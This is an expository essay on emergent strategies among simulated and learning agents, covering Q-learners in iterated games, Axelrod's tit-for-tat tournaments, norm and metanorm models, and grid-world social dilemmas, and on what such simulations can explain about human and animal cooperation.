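# Emergent strategies in simulated agents and what they tell us about real social behaviour

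## What an emergent strategy is and what it takes to explain one

An emergent strategy is a regular way of acting that appears among agents through evolution, learning or interaction, without anyone having written it into them. Economists, biologists, computer scientists and social scientists study such strategies by placing simulated agents in a game or an artificial world and recording what they do. The agents may end up taking turns, keeping prices high or calling things by the same names. People and firms do these things too, so researchers often hope that a simulation will help explain human behaviour, but even a very small simulation shows how much work such an explanation takes.

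In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) had two learning agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, each agent either cooperates or defects. Each earns 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3.8 and the cooperator 1.8. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each individual gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. The agents began by defecting in every round and, given suitable starting values, ended by cooperating in every round.

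Suppose an experimenter now forces one of them to defect once. In the next round both agents defect, and in the round after that both cooperate again. An observer will want to call the round of mutual defection a punishment and the return to cooperation forgiveness. The payoffs fit this description, since the deviating agent collects 3.8 + 2 = 5.8 over the two rounds, compared with 7.2 from steady cooperation.

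The agents' policy, the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, is much simpler than that story. These agents observe only the previous round, so a policy is a short table. They learned the one that game theorists call Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift.

| Previous round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Grim trigger | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
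| Only one cooperated | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Both defected | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |

Under Pavlov, the agent that defected and the agent that suffered from it do the same thing next, because the table does not distinguish offender from victim. "Punishment" may still be a fair name for the rule's effect, but it is an interpretation, and it involves three questions that need separate answers: what strategy the agents are following, why they settled on it, and whether it tells us anything about people, animals or markets.

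### Why watching is not enough

Once cooperation is under way, a pair of agents playing Pavlov, a pair playing grim trigger and a pair that always cooperates will leave identical records. This is underdetermination, where several different strategies or causes can produce the same observed behaviour. The policies in the table differ only in their off-path behaviour, which is what a policy would do in situations that do not arise in its normal play. A single defection distinguishes them, because always-cooperate continues to cooperate, Pavlov resumes cooperating after a round, and grim trigger never cooperates again.

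Identifying a strategy requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an agent, its inputs or its world to test what causes a behaviour. These tests are cleanest on a frozen policy, one with learning and exploration switched off, because it cannot change during the test. A single test can still mislead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found that a pattern interpreted as punishment in pricing programs failed several further tests of this kind.

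Another useful test is to pair an agent with a new partner. If the two still cooperate, each agent's strategy does not depend on its original partner. If cooperation collapses, the behaviour may have been a convention of the original pair, which is a shared way of acting that works because others follow it, even though a different one would have worked as well.

### How a learning agent comes by its strategy

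The agents above learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error so as to obtain more reward. Their particular method, Q-learning, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. The number estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action there, with later rewards counting for less. After each round the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

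Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry available in that situation. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Bertrand and colleagues used γ = 0.6 and α = 0.1.

Suppose two agents have just defected together, and the table gives 6 for defecting again and 5.2 for cooperating. Both defect because that entry is higher, earn 2 each and return to the same situation. The new estimate for defecting is 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.6, and the entry moves a tenth of the way towards it, from 6 to 5.96. Repeating this step lowers the entry towards 5, the discounted value of defecting together for ever. After 40 rounds the entry is below 5.2, so the agents try cooperating.

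The agents tried cooperation because its untested entry happened to start a little too high. If that entry starts at 4.9 and the agents never explore, meaning they never make random moves, they defect forever. From the higher start, the pair first alternates between joint cooperation and joint defection. Then the entry for defecting after joint cooperation also falls, which completes the Pavlov strategy. Bertrand and colleagues proved that this sequence follows from a range of such "optimistic" starting values. With occasional exploration, their agents still reached a cooperative policy with high probability, provided that the exploration and learning rates were small enough. When a fifth of the moves were exploratory, cooperation failed.

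Their proof covers self-play, in which both agents read from one shared table. Most of the research uses co-training, in which agents learn at the same time. Each agent's environment includes the others, so it changes as they learn, and the outcome becomes harder to predict.

The effect of the starting point is clearest in a game with no dilemma. Komatsu (2026), in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, gave two separate Q-learners rewards of 3 for joint cooperation, 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for cooperating with a defector and 0 for joint defection. Cooperating earns a higher reward whatever the other agent does. Komatsu trained 1,000 pairs from each of several starting conditions. When the agents began by moving at random, every pair learned to cooperate always, whatever the starting values in their Q-tables. When they began by exploring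 in only 2% of moves, the starting values largely determined what they learned. Of the pairs whose starting values favoured win-stay, lose-shift, 999 learned it. Of those whose values favoured cooperating only after joint defection, 993 learned that, so their rewards alternated between 3 and 0, averaging 1.5. Of the pairs whose tables started with zeros, 823 learned to cooperate always, 64 learned win-stay, lose-shift and 13 learned the alternating strategy.

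Win-stay, lose-shift also answers a defection with a defection in this game, even though defecting on a cooperator earns less than cooperating, so there is nothing to deter. Finding a strategy that looks like punishment therefore does not show that agents learned it because it deters defection. It may well deter defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but that has to be established separately.

Learning settings also matter in the prisoner's dilemma. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes how the learning rate and the discount factor determine whether two learners reach high, low or no cooperation. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) count 16 policies for an agent with one round of memory, and so 256 pairs of policies. They show that learners that never stop exploring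 keep moving among these pairs, so it makes sense to measure the share of time a pair spends cooperating. They derived a threshold for the discount factor above which the learners should cooperate most of the time. The threshold rises with the amount of exploration, and it predicted the outcomes of their simulations well.

### One game, two equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium when it is played once, and in it both players defect. Repeating the game adds others. For agents that remember one round, always-defect is still an equilibrium, but Pavlov and grim trigger can be equilibria too. Equilibrium selection is the question of which of several possible equilibria a population reaches, and why.

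The stag hunt shows the problem in its simplest form. Two agents each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and foraging, which is safe. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, set the payoff for a joint hunt at 2 and for foraging at 1, and varied the payoff for hunting alone. With −2 for the lone hunter the game looks like this, the row agent's payoff first:

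| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **Agent forages** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

An agent that switches alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 1 if both were hunting, and from 1 to −2 if both were foraging. So both outcomes are equilibria, though both agents prefer hunting together.

Which one they reach depends on what they initially expect of each other. If an agent assigns probability p to its partner hunting, then hunting is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) on average and foraging is worth 1, so hunting is better only if p exceeds 3/4. Suppose each agent picks the better option and then adjusts p towards what its partner did. Two agents that both start above 3/4 will hunt, grow more confident and keep hunting, while two that both start below 3/4 will keep foraging. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

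An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends in that outcome. If the starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one pair in sixteen is certain to end up hunting and nine in sixteen are certain to end up foraging. Raising the lone hunter's payoff from −2 to 0 lowers the critical belief to 1/2, which makes the two shares a quarter each. The odds change even though the payoffs in the two equilibria stay the same, because the lone hunter's payoff arises only when the two players choose differently.

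The learning rule also affects the basins. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) started stag-hunt learners from each point of a 21 × 21 grid. Ordinary policy-gradient learners, which shift their action probabilities directly towards higher reward, reached joint hunting from 27.0% of the points. A version that accounted for its effect on the partner's learning reached it from 42.6%. Hunting together gave the highest reward in all of these runs, but most of them ended in foraging, so the higher reward alone cannot explain why learners hunt.

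### Where the behaviour can come from

The explanation for a strategy also depends on what kind of agent uses it. When agents are programmed, the modeller writes their rules, and only the collective result can be surprising. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, the standard example, households move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and a mixed neighbourhood can become divided.

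Evolved agents get their strategies from selection. Successful variants leave more copies, and random changes produce new variants. The programmer still chooses the payoffs and which strategies can compete, and those choices can determine the result. Arnold (2013), in *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, makes this criticism of the famous success of tit for tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. The behaviour of reward-trained agents, like the Q-learners above, depends on the rewards, starting values, exploration schedule and training partners.

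A language-model agent is a language model prompted to act over many steps, usually with a role, a memory and a set of actions. Behaviour in a simulation may come from the agents' interaction, from the wording of the prompt, or from the model's training text, much of which is about how people behave. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, point out that a simulation can therefore appear to explain a social pattern while producing it in an unrelated way. For example, a prompt can force the outcome.

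### From a possible cause to an actual one

Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which offer a mechanism that could produce an outcome, from how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that does produce it in the real world (*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, 2026). Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. A person can multiply numbers correctly using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people do not multiply that way.

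A simulation on its own gives the first kind. Arnold goes further and argues that it may prove only a logical possibility, a result that follows from the model's assumptions but might be impossible in reality. He allows that such a proof has value if the result is surprising, if an otherwise good explanation depends on whether the mechanism could work at all, or if researchers can trace the mechanism in the field. He thinks Schelling's model meets the last condition, because researchers can find out whether and why households move. Even then, they have to rule out other causes of segregation before attributing it to the model's mechanism.

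Researchers can test a cause in a simulation by changing it and holding the rest fixed. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, added one behavioural rule at a time to groups of language-model agents and compared each group with a matched one that lacked the rule. They also read the logs, which mattered because a rule can have an effect without working through the mechanism being studied. In a simulation of how cooperation spreads from person to person, some rules changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so contagion could not have caused that change.

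Claims about real behaviour need real-world evidence. A modest standard is that the model reproduces a stylized fact, a robust and simply stated regularity in real behaviour. Whether the simulation looks believable is an even weaker test, but a review cited by Zhao and colleagues found that it was the main one in 22 of 35 simulations with language models. Modellers can make a stronger case by using measured inputs, testing predictions against data they have not already used and, where possible, intervening on the proposed cause in the real world. These standards bear on external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it.

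The stag hunt illustrates how much a match between simulated and human behaviour can tell us. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) cites experiments in which people chose Stag more often the larger its basin of attraction, measured by the range of beliefs that make Stag the better choice. In one version of the game, a player should hunt stag only if at least 75% sure that the partner will too, the same threshold as in the example above. So a quantity that affects what simulated agents learn also predicts human choices. But the paper also cites a model in which people reach the better equilibrium by reasoning a few steps ahead about each other, even when its basin is less than half of the whole. First-round choices could help distinguish such reasoning from learning, because players have not yet had any feedback to learn from.

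## Tit for tat and punishment norms in Axelrod's simulations

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to write computer programs to play it against one another. He received fourteen. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. People wrote these strategies, so they were not emergent, but nobody programmed the ranking or, in Axelrod's later simulations, the mix of strategies on which a population settled.

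### The two tournaments

Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. If both programs cooperated in a round, each earned 3 points, and if both defected, each earned 1. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other got nothing. Two programs that always cooperated would therefore finish a match with 600 points each, and two that always defected would finish with 200 each.

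*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. Tit for tat averaged 504 points a match and the runner-up 500. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that are never the first to defect, and they scored close to 600 against each other. Their order therefore depended on what they scored against the seven programs below them, especially the two that Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit for tat scored 597 points against each kingmaker. The runner-up scored 601 against one and only 310 against the other, and the third-place program scored 158 and 433.

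Tit for tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It won none of its fifteen matches and came first only because Axelrod ranked the programs by total points.

The second tournament had 63 programs, submitted by entrants who knew the results of the first. Axelrod also removed the known last round, in which a program could defect without retaliation. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the format as five matches per pair, of 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds, lengths that Axelrod had drawn at random beforehand. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod credited its niceness, prompt retaliation, readiness to resume cooperation as soon as its partner did, and clarity, which let the other player work out its strategy.

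### When tit for tat resists invasion

A tournament ranks programs against a fixed set of opponents. Axelrod also asked whether tit for tat would survive in a population where everybody played it and a newcomer used a different strategy. The answer depends on w, the chance that two players who have just played a round will play another.

In such a population everyone cooperates and expects to earn

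3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

The newcomer's partner reacts only to the last move, so the newcomer is always in one of two positions: the partner is about to cooperate, or the partner is about to defect. It can do no better than to make the same choice each time a position recurs, which leaves three courses of play to check:

- Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − w), the same as everybody else.
- Defecting throughout earns 5 once and 1 ever after, or 5 + w/(1 − w). This is no improvement if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, that is, if w ≥ 1/2.
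- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − w²). This is no improvement if 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, that is, if w ≥ 2/3.

Tit for tat therefore resists invasion when w is at least two thirds, that is, when a pair plays at least three rounds on average. For his second tournament, Axelrod drew the match lengths from a distribution with w = 0.9965, far above the threshold. He proved the general result mathematically. In *How Models Fail*, Arnold (2015) severely criticises the project but accepts this result as its only conclusion that stands without qualification.

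That conclusion is narrow, though, because always-defect also resists invasion, whatever the value of w. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors gives away the first round and gains nothing later, so reciprocity can get started only if its first users meet each other often enough. When w is 0.9, a tit-for-tat player earns 30 against another tit-for-tat player and 9 against a defector, while two defectors earn 10 each. A small group of tit-for-tat newcomers that plays a share s of its matches within the group does better than the defectors around it when 30s + 9(1 − s) > 10, so s need only exceed 1/21, or just under 5%. This is the sense in which Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton, in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), hold that reciprocity can gain a foothold in an asocial world.

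The threshold also does not keep out players who cooperate unconditionally. They earn exactly what tit for tat earns, so their numbers can grow by chance, and once they are common, defectors can exploit them. In *Twenty Years on*, a review of the simulations that followed Axelrod's, Hoffmann (2000) describes populations that swing between cooperation and defection over thousands of generations for this reason. The swings stop when players sometimes make mistakes, because mistakes expose the difference between players who retaliate and those who do not.

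### How far the win depended on the entrants

The code for the first tournament is lost, but the programs submitted to the second survive. Knight and colleagues made them run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for tat won 63% of the repetitions. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in 1980, won 31%. It behaves much like tit for tat, but it can escape long runs of retaliation and switches to defection against partners that seem random or hostile.

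The other programs in the second tournament suited tit for tat. Programs cooperated 75% of the time across all matches, partly because many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed programs to work well with tit for tat. When Knight and colleagues added one outside strategy at a time from a library of 209, tit for tat won about 85% of the enlarged tournaments. It still won 61% when they added three at a time, which left the original entries as most of the field.

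When all 209 outside strategies joined the original field, strategies that researchers had trained by evolutionary or similar methods took most of the leading places, and the best original entry, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports that tit for tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament among 176 strategies. Tit for tat also did worse in the original field when even 1% of moves went wrong.

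Tit for tat's win also depended on how the tournament was scored. Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to recalculate the winner under a two-stage format, in which the best program from each of three groups of five went through to a final. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit for tat won 11% of the time, the original runner-up 30% and another nice program 25%. The eight nice programs together won 99.7% of the time. The change of format therefore weakened the case for tit for tat much more than the case for niceness.

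As further evidence, Axelrod simulated a population in which higher-scoring programs became more common from one generation to the next. Tit for tat ended as the most common program, but Binmore (1998), in a review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, points out that it made up only a little more than a sixth of the final population. Axelrod had tried six starting mixes, and tit for tat became the most common program in five of them. When the economist Bruce Linster explored the starting mixes systematically, it did so in about a quarter of them. Linster also ran simulations with a less arbitrary set of strategies, all 26 that a machine with at most two internal states can carry out. From a wide range of starting points, grim trigger took over more than half of the population, even though it never forgives a defection.

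Nice strategies did not always prevail either. Axelrod later ran 40 simulations of 50 generations each, in which strategies could mutate and recombine. In 11 of them, strategies that began by trying to exploit their partners were thriving at the end. He expected them to die out once the strategies they could exploit were gone. But according to Binmore, much longer runs by Daniel Probst showed that the early success of strategies like tit for tat was temporary, and the exploiters took over. The simplest of these exploiters is a version of win-stay, lose-shift that opens with a defection. Two copies of it defect once and cooperate from then on, which is also how the Q-learners of the previous section ended up. Cooperation was therefore common at the end of these runs, even though the strategies that sustained it were not nice.

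### Generous tit for tat and learners with different speeds

Tit for tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident changes the pattern. A player who sometimes cooperates after the other defects can break the cycle.

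A reactive strategy depends only on the partner's last move. It is written as (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating after the partner has cooperated and q is the probability of cooperating after the partner has defected. Always-defect is (0, 0), always-cooperate is (1, 1) and tit for tat is (1, 0). Generous tit for tat keeps p at 1 and sets q between 0 and 1, so it always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. Win-stay, lose-shift is not reactive because it also depends on the player's own last move.

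Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied a large population of agents that learn their values of p and q. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c (1/2 in the main simulations) and raises the partner's by b (1). Each of 2,500 agents began with random values, played all the others, and then shifted its p and q in the direction that would most increase its own average payoff. The learning rate set the size of the shift. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the whole population ended at always-defect. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 but still averaged 0.2, the population approached generous tit for tat, and average payoffs were nearly as high as under full cooperation.

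The explanation starts from what a selfish learner gains by cooperating more. Let x₁ be the share of rounds in which the learner cooperates over the long run, and x₂ the partner's share. The partner cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and p₂ after a cooperation, so x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁, where r₂ = p₂ − q₂ measures how strongly the partner reciprocates. The learner's payoff per round is then

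bx₂ − cx₁ = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁

Cooperating more benefits an agent only if r₂ is greater than c/b, which here is 1/2. Among agents with random strategies, r₂ averages zero, so at first every agent learns to cooperate less, and forgiveness falls to its minimum throughout the population. The outcome then depends on how many agents still have a high p, because cooperation is beneficial only with those partners.

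Slow learners can bring cooperation back after most of the population has turned to defection. Early on, agents gain most by lowering both p, the probability of cooperating after a partner cooperates, and q, the probability of cooperating after a partner defects. Fast learners do this until they always defect, while slow learners have hardly changed. Once surrounded by defectors, a slow learner gains by lowering q, but its p stays high because its partners cooperate too rarely for p to affect its payoff much. If enough such agents remain, cooperation becomes advantageous again and p rises across the population. Then q rises too, until p − q has fallen back to 1/2. At that point an agent's payoff no longer depends on how often it cooperates, so it has no incentive to change. With these payoffs, the population ends up forgiving about half of all defections.

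Wolfe and Plotkin checked this account by changing the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. A population switched from varied rates to a single low rate still reached generous tit for tat, and one switched from a single rate to varied rates still reached always-defect. So the variation matters early, when it preserves agents who reciprocate. Small random disturbances in the learning can also preserve them. These disturbances led populations with equal rates to something close to generous tit for tat, although an isolated pair of learners with the same disturbances still ended in defection. The ratio of benefit to cost matters too, and for some ratios no amount of variation was enough.

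Wolfe and Plotkin note that people and animals differ in how fast they learn, which makes one of the model's assumptions realistic. Other assumptions are much less so. For example, each agent computes its best direction of change exactly, against the whole population at once. The result shows how selfish learners could arrive at generous reciprocity, but nobody has yet shown that any real population developed it this way.

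### Norms, and norms about enforcing norms

Withholding cooperation punishes only the defector when there are two players, but it hurts everybody in a larger group, so Axelrod turned in 1986 to punishment that singles out the offender. Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt his model and describe it in full in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005).

In the norms game, each of twenty agents has a boldness and a vengefulness, both between 0 and 1. Each opportunity to defect comes with a new, randomly drawn chance that any given other agent will see the defection, and the agent defects if its boldness is higher than that chance. A defector gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. An agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. After every agent has had four opportunities, those that scored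 well above average leave two offspring and those that scored well below average leave none, with occasional mutations.

Deterrence benefits every agent, but only those that punish lose points to provide it. Agents that leave punishment to others score higher, so vengefulness falls and boldness then becomes safe. Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each and saw three different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations and confirmed that the norm almost always collapses.

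Axelrod proposed a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. In the metanorms game, an agent that sees a defection and lets it pass may itself be seen and punished by others. Each punishment again lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the punished agent's by 9. A single number, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment. Defection nearly disappeared in all five of Axelrod's runs, which again lasted 100 generations, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent it if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

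After 100 generations, Galan and Izquierdo also found the norm in place in almost every run, but it usually collapsed later. They showed mathematically that the starting conditions make no difference in the long run, because mutation can carry the population from any state to any other. They then varied the settings and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each.

| Metanorms game | Generations | What happened to the norm |
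|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings | up to 1,000,000 | held at first, usually collapsed later |
| A tenth of the mutation rate | up to 200,000 | collapsed sooner and stayed down more reliably |
| Punishing non-punishers costs both sides a tenth as much | up to 200,000 | collapsed quickly |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | up to 200,000 | collapsed quickly and almost permanently |
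| Defecting earns 10 instead of 3 | up to 200,000 | held in almost all runs |

In the last row, a greater temptation made the norm more secure, which looks like a mistake but follows from how the norm fails. Once boldness is very low, agents rarely defect, and the few defections are hard to see. An agent that would not punish a defector is then unlikely to be found out, so nothing keeps vengefulness high and it can drift downwards. When an agent does defect again, too few others will react. A higher temptation keeps some defections occurring, so agents that let them pass continue to be punished. Selection cannot preserve vengefulness among agents who never see a defection, because this off-path behaviour never affects their payoffs. The same point bears on claims that pricing algorithms hold each other to high prices by threats they never have to carry out.

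Galan and Izquierdo defend the relevance of million-generation runs to human societies by arguing that Axelrod's model does not specify how much real time a generation represents, and that whether metanorms can sustain a norm is a question about the long run. The payoffs are a more serious problem, whatever the time scale. Under Axelrod's settings, an agent can gain 3 points a round by defecting, while others can take up to 3,078 points from it for failing to punish. People may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but they seldom grumble as loudly at those who did not complain. When the penalties for not punishing were milder, the norm failed early.

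Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms* (2009), generally supported Axelrod's results. It differs from Galan and Izquierdo on the use of a single number for vengefulness. They expect the norm to fail if agents can punish defectors without also punishing those who let defections pass, but the replication did not support the idea that the two have to go together.

### Trenches, sticklebacks and laboratories

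Axelrod's best-known real-world example comes from the First World War. On some stretches of the Western Front, British and German soldiers avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. Tony Ashworth documented this "live and let live" system in a 1980 historical study, and Axelrod interpreted it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A unit would do better in any one exchange by shooting to kill, but both sides preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing, and the same units faced each other day after day. Restraint could last because each side could retaliate if the other broke it.

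Game theorists have disputed whether the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma. Arnold objects that even if they were, the model adds nothing to Ashworth's own explanation. Ashworth traced the truces to several causes, including the wish to survive, sympathy with the men opposite, bad weather, Christmas truces and shared routines such as breakfast times. The model can represent these causes only as part of the payoffs, which nobody can measure. Ashworth also found that the system prevailed in only about a third of cases and did not develop where elite troops held the line. Saying that elite troops had different payoffs only restates this finding.

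The threshold worked out above does not help either. With the tournament's payoffs, three expected exchanges are enough to make reciprocity stable, and most units in a static trench line could expect more than that, so repetition alone would predict truces nearly everywhere. Different payoffs would give a different threshold, but there is no independent way to choose the payoffs.

Binmore objects that tit for tat does not explain how the truces began. The strategy opens with cooperation, but these soldiers began by trying to kill each other. Explaining the truces by tit for tat therefore takes for granted the change from fighting to restraint that needs to be explained.

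A defender might answer that the two accounts need not compete, because Axelrod sought the general conditions that favour cooperation, while Ashworth described the particular ways it came about. Arnold accepts this distinction but insists that a general explanation must also be testable, and that nobody has identified the model's mechanism in the historical record.

The most serious attempt to find tit for tat among animals involved sticklebacks. When a predator approaches a shoal, one or two fish often swim out to inspect it. In 1987 the biologist Manfred Milinski used a mirror to give a single fish an apparent companion that either kept up or fell behind. The real fish stopped advancing when its companion hung back, as a tit-for-tat player would. But the experiment changed the danger to the fish along with the companion's behaviour. A fish is less likely to be eaten when another swims beside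 it, so it might advance in company and hesitate alone without reciprocating anything. Ten years later Milinski and a colleague, Geoffrey Parker, concluded that they could not tell from the data whether the fish were cooperating at all.

Laboratory experiments with people avoid part of the problem, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and the chance of another round. But it is still hard to tell strategies apart when people cooperate throughout. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette therefore had participants specify a complete plan of action, which was then played on their behalf. Three simple strategies accounted for most of the plans: always-defect, tit for tat and grim trigger. They also found that statistical methods can recover the strategies fairly well from round-by-round choices alone, but only under certain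 conditions.

Tit for tat is one of the strategies people use when they play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but that does not show that they acquired it by anything like Axelrod's process. Returning like for like is familiar from many parts of life, and participants may have brought the habit with them. People also often use grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, and this is evidence against the idea that forgiveness is what makes a strategy attractive.

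### Why Schelling's model is easier to test

Arnold extends his criticism beyond the trenches and the sticklebacks to the long series of published variations on Axelrod's model. He argues that practically none of them has explained a particular instance of cooperation. He cites a survey of cooperation among animals by the biologist Lee Dugatkin, who listed more than two dozen variants and could not match any of them to a species. One reason is that the payoffs, which stand for changes in the number of offspring, are hard to measure. Apes may well benefit from having their backs groomed, but nobody knows how many more offspring they have as a result.

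In *What's wrong with social simulations?* (2014), Arnold contrasts this record with Schelling's segregation model, in which households on a checkerboard move when too few neighbours belong to their own group. Separate districts form even if every household would be happy in a mixed area and needs only 30% of its neighbours to be from its own group. Segregation on a map therefore does not prove that the residents wanted it.

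Schelling's model is as simple as Axelrod's, and Schelling did not test it against data either. But Arnold argues that others could test Schelling's model, unlike Axelrod's, by asking households how many neighbours of another group they would accept. Rough answers would be enough, because the model produces segregation over a wide range of thresholds and layouts. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are hard to measure and small differences in them can change which strategy wins, so a rough estimate is of little use.

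The test only partly supported Schelling's model. Research on American neighbourhoods suggests that residents react more to the mix they expect in future than to the present one, and Arnold concludes that the model's central assumption is wrong as it stands. He still counts this in the model's favour, because data could show where it fails.

Defenders of Axelrod's approach claim less for it than he did. Hoffmann grants that the results are sensitive to the players' memory, the starting population, who meets whom, how strategies spread, the payoffs, the number of rounds and the rate of mistakes, but he values the simulations for identifying these conditions. In his view, they have produced cooperation under many combinations of the conditions, usually through some conditional strategy though not always tit for tat, and together they provide a framework for asking when cooperation is likely.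 Hoffmann adds that the framework applies to many realistic situations, but he cites only the stickleback study. Game theorists had known since the 1950s, before Axelrod's work, that repetition makes cooperation one of a great many possible equilibria. Binmore credits Axelrod with persuading them to look to evolution to explain which equilibrium a population reaches.

Laboratory experiments offer the framework its best support so far. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that the strategies people chose varied systematically with the parameters of the game. Experimenters can therefore test claims about which conditions favour cooperation when they control those conditions. Nobody controls them in trench warfare or fish shoals, and researchers there would first have to find a way to measure what the soldiers or fish stood to gain.

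## Apple gathering, stag hunts and food taboos in grid worlds

In the games described so far, an agent cooperates or defects by picking one of two moves. People who share a fishery or a pasture cooperate or defect through a long series of small actions, some of which take skill, and they can see part of what the others are doing as they go. To study this, researchers put learning agents in a grid world, a simple two-dimensional map where they move from square to square, collect things and get in each other's way.

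### From small moves to a payoff table

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for a social dilemma that plays out over many moves. At each step, their agents chose among eight actions: moving in one of four directions, turning left or right, standing still, and using a beam or similar device. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, and each agent saw only the part of the map around it. Cooperation and defection describe an agent's whole policy rather than any single action, and often only by degree.

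The agents used the Q-learning rule explained in the first section. Each agent had a neural network that estimated the Q-values from the image in front of it, because a table with a row for every possible view of the map would be far too large. The two agents in each game learned by co-training.

To find out whether such a game is a social dilemma, researchers work back from the trained policies to a payoff table:

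1. They choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires at its rival, and set thresholds that separate cooperating policies from defecting ones.
2. They train agents in conditions that produce each kind.
3. They let two cooperators, two defectors and mixed pairs play many episodes, and enter the average rewards in the table.

Two cooperators each earn R, and two defectors each earn P. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator earns S and the defector earns T. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both, the stag hunt only fear, and chicken only greed.

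A table obtained this way depends on the policies used to produce it. An agent that trained where nobody fired at it has had little practice at dodging, so a low S may reflect its inexperience as well as the disadvantage of restraint.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents earn 1 point for every apple they pick, and each apple grows back after a fixed time. An agent that hits its rival twice with a beam removes it from the game for a while. Hitting earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

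Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps in worlds that differed in how fast apples grew back and how long a hit removed a rival. The agents fired more when apples were scarce and when removals lasted longer. Where apples grew back very quickly, agents had no reason to fire, because one agent could not have picked them all. Most of the social dilemmas among these worlds were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none.

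In Wolfpack, two agents, the wolves, chase a moving prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are within it. The wolves hunted together more often when the group reward or the distance was larger. Some met before chasing the prey, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. Depending on the settings, the payoff table was a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken.

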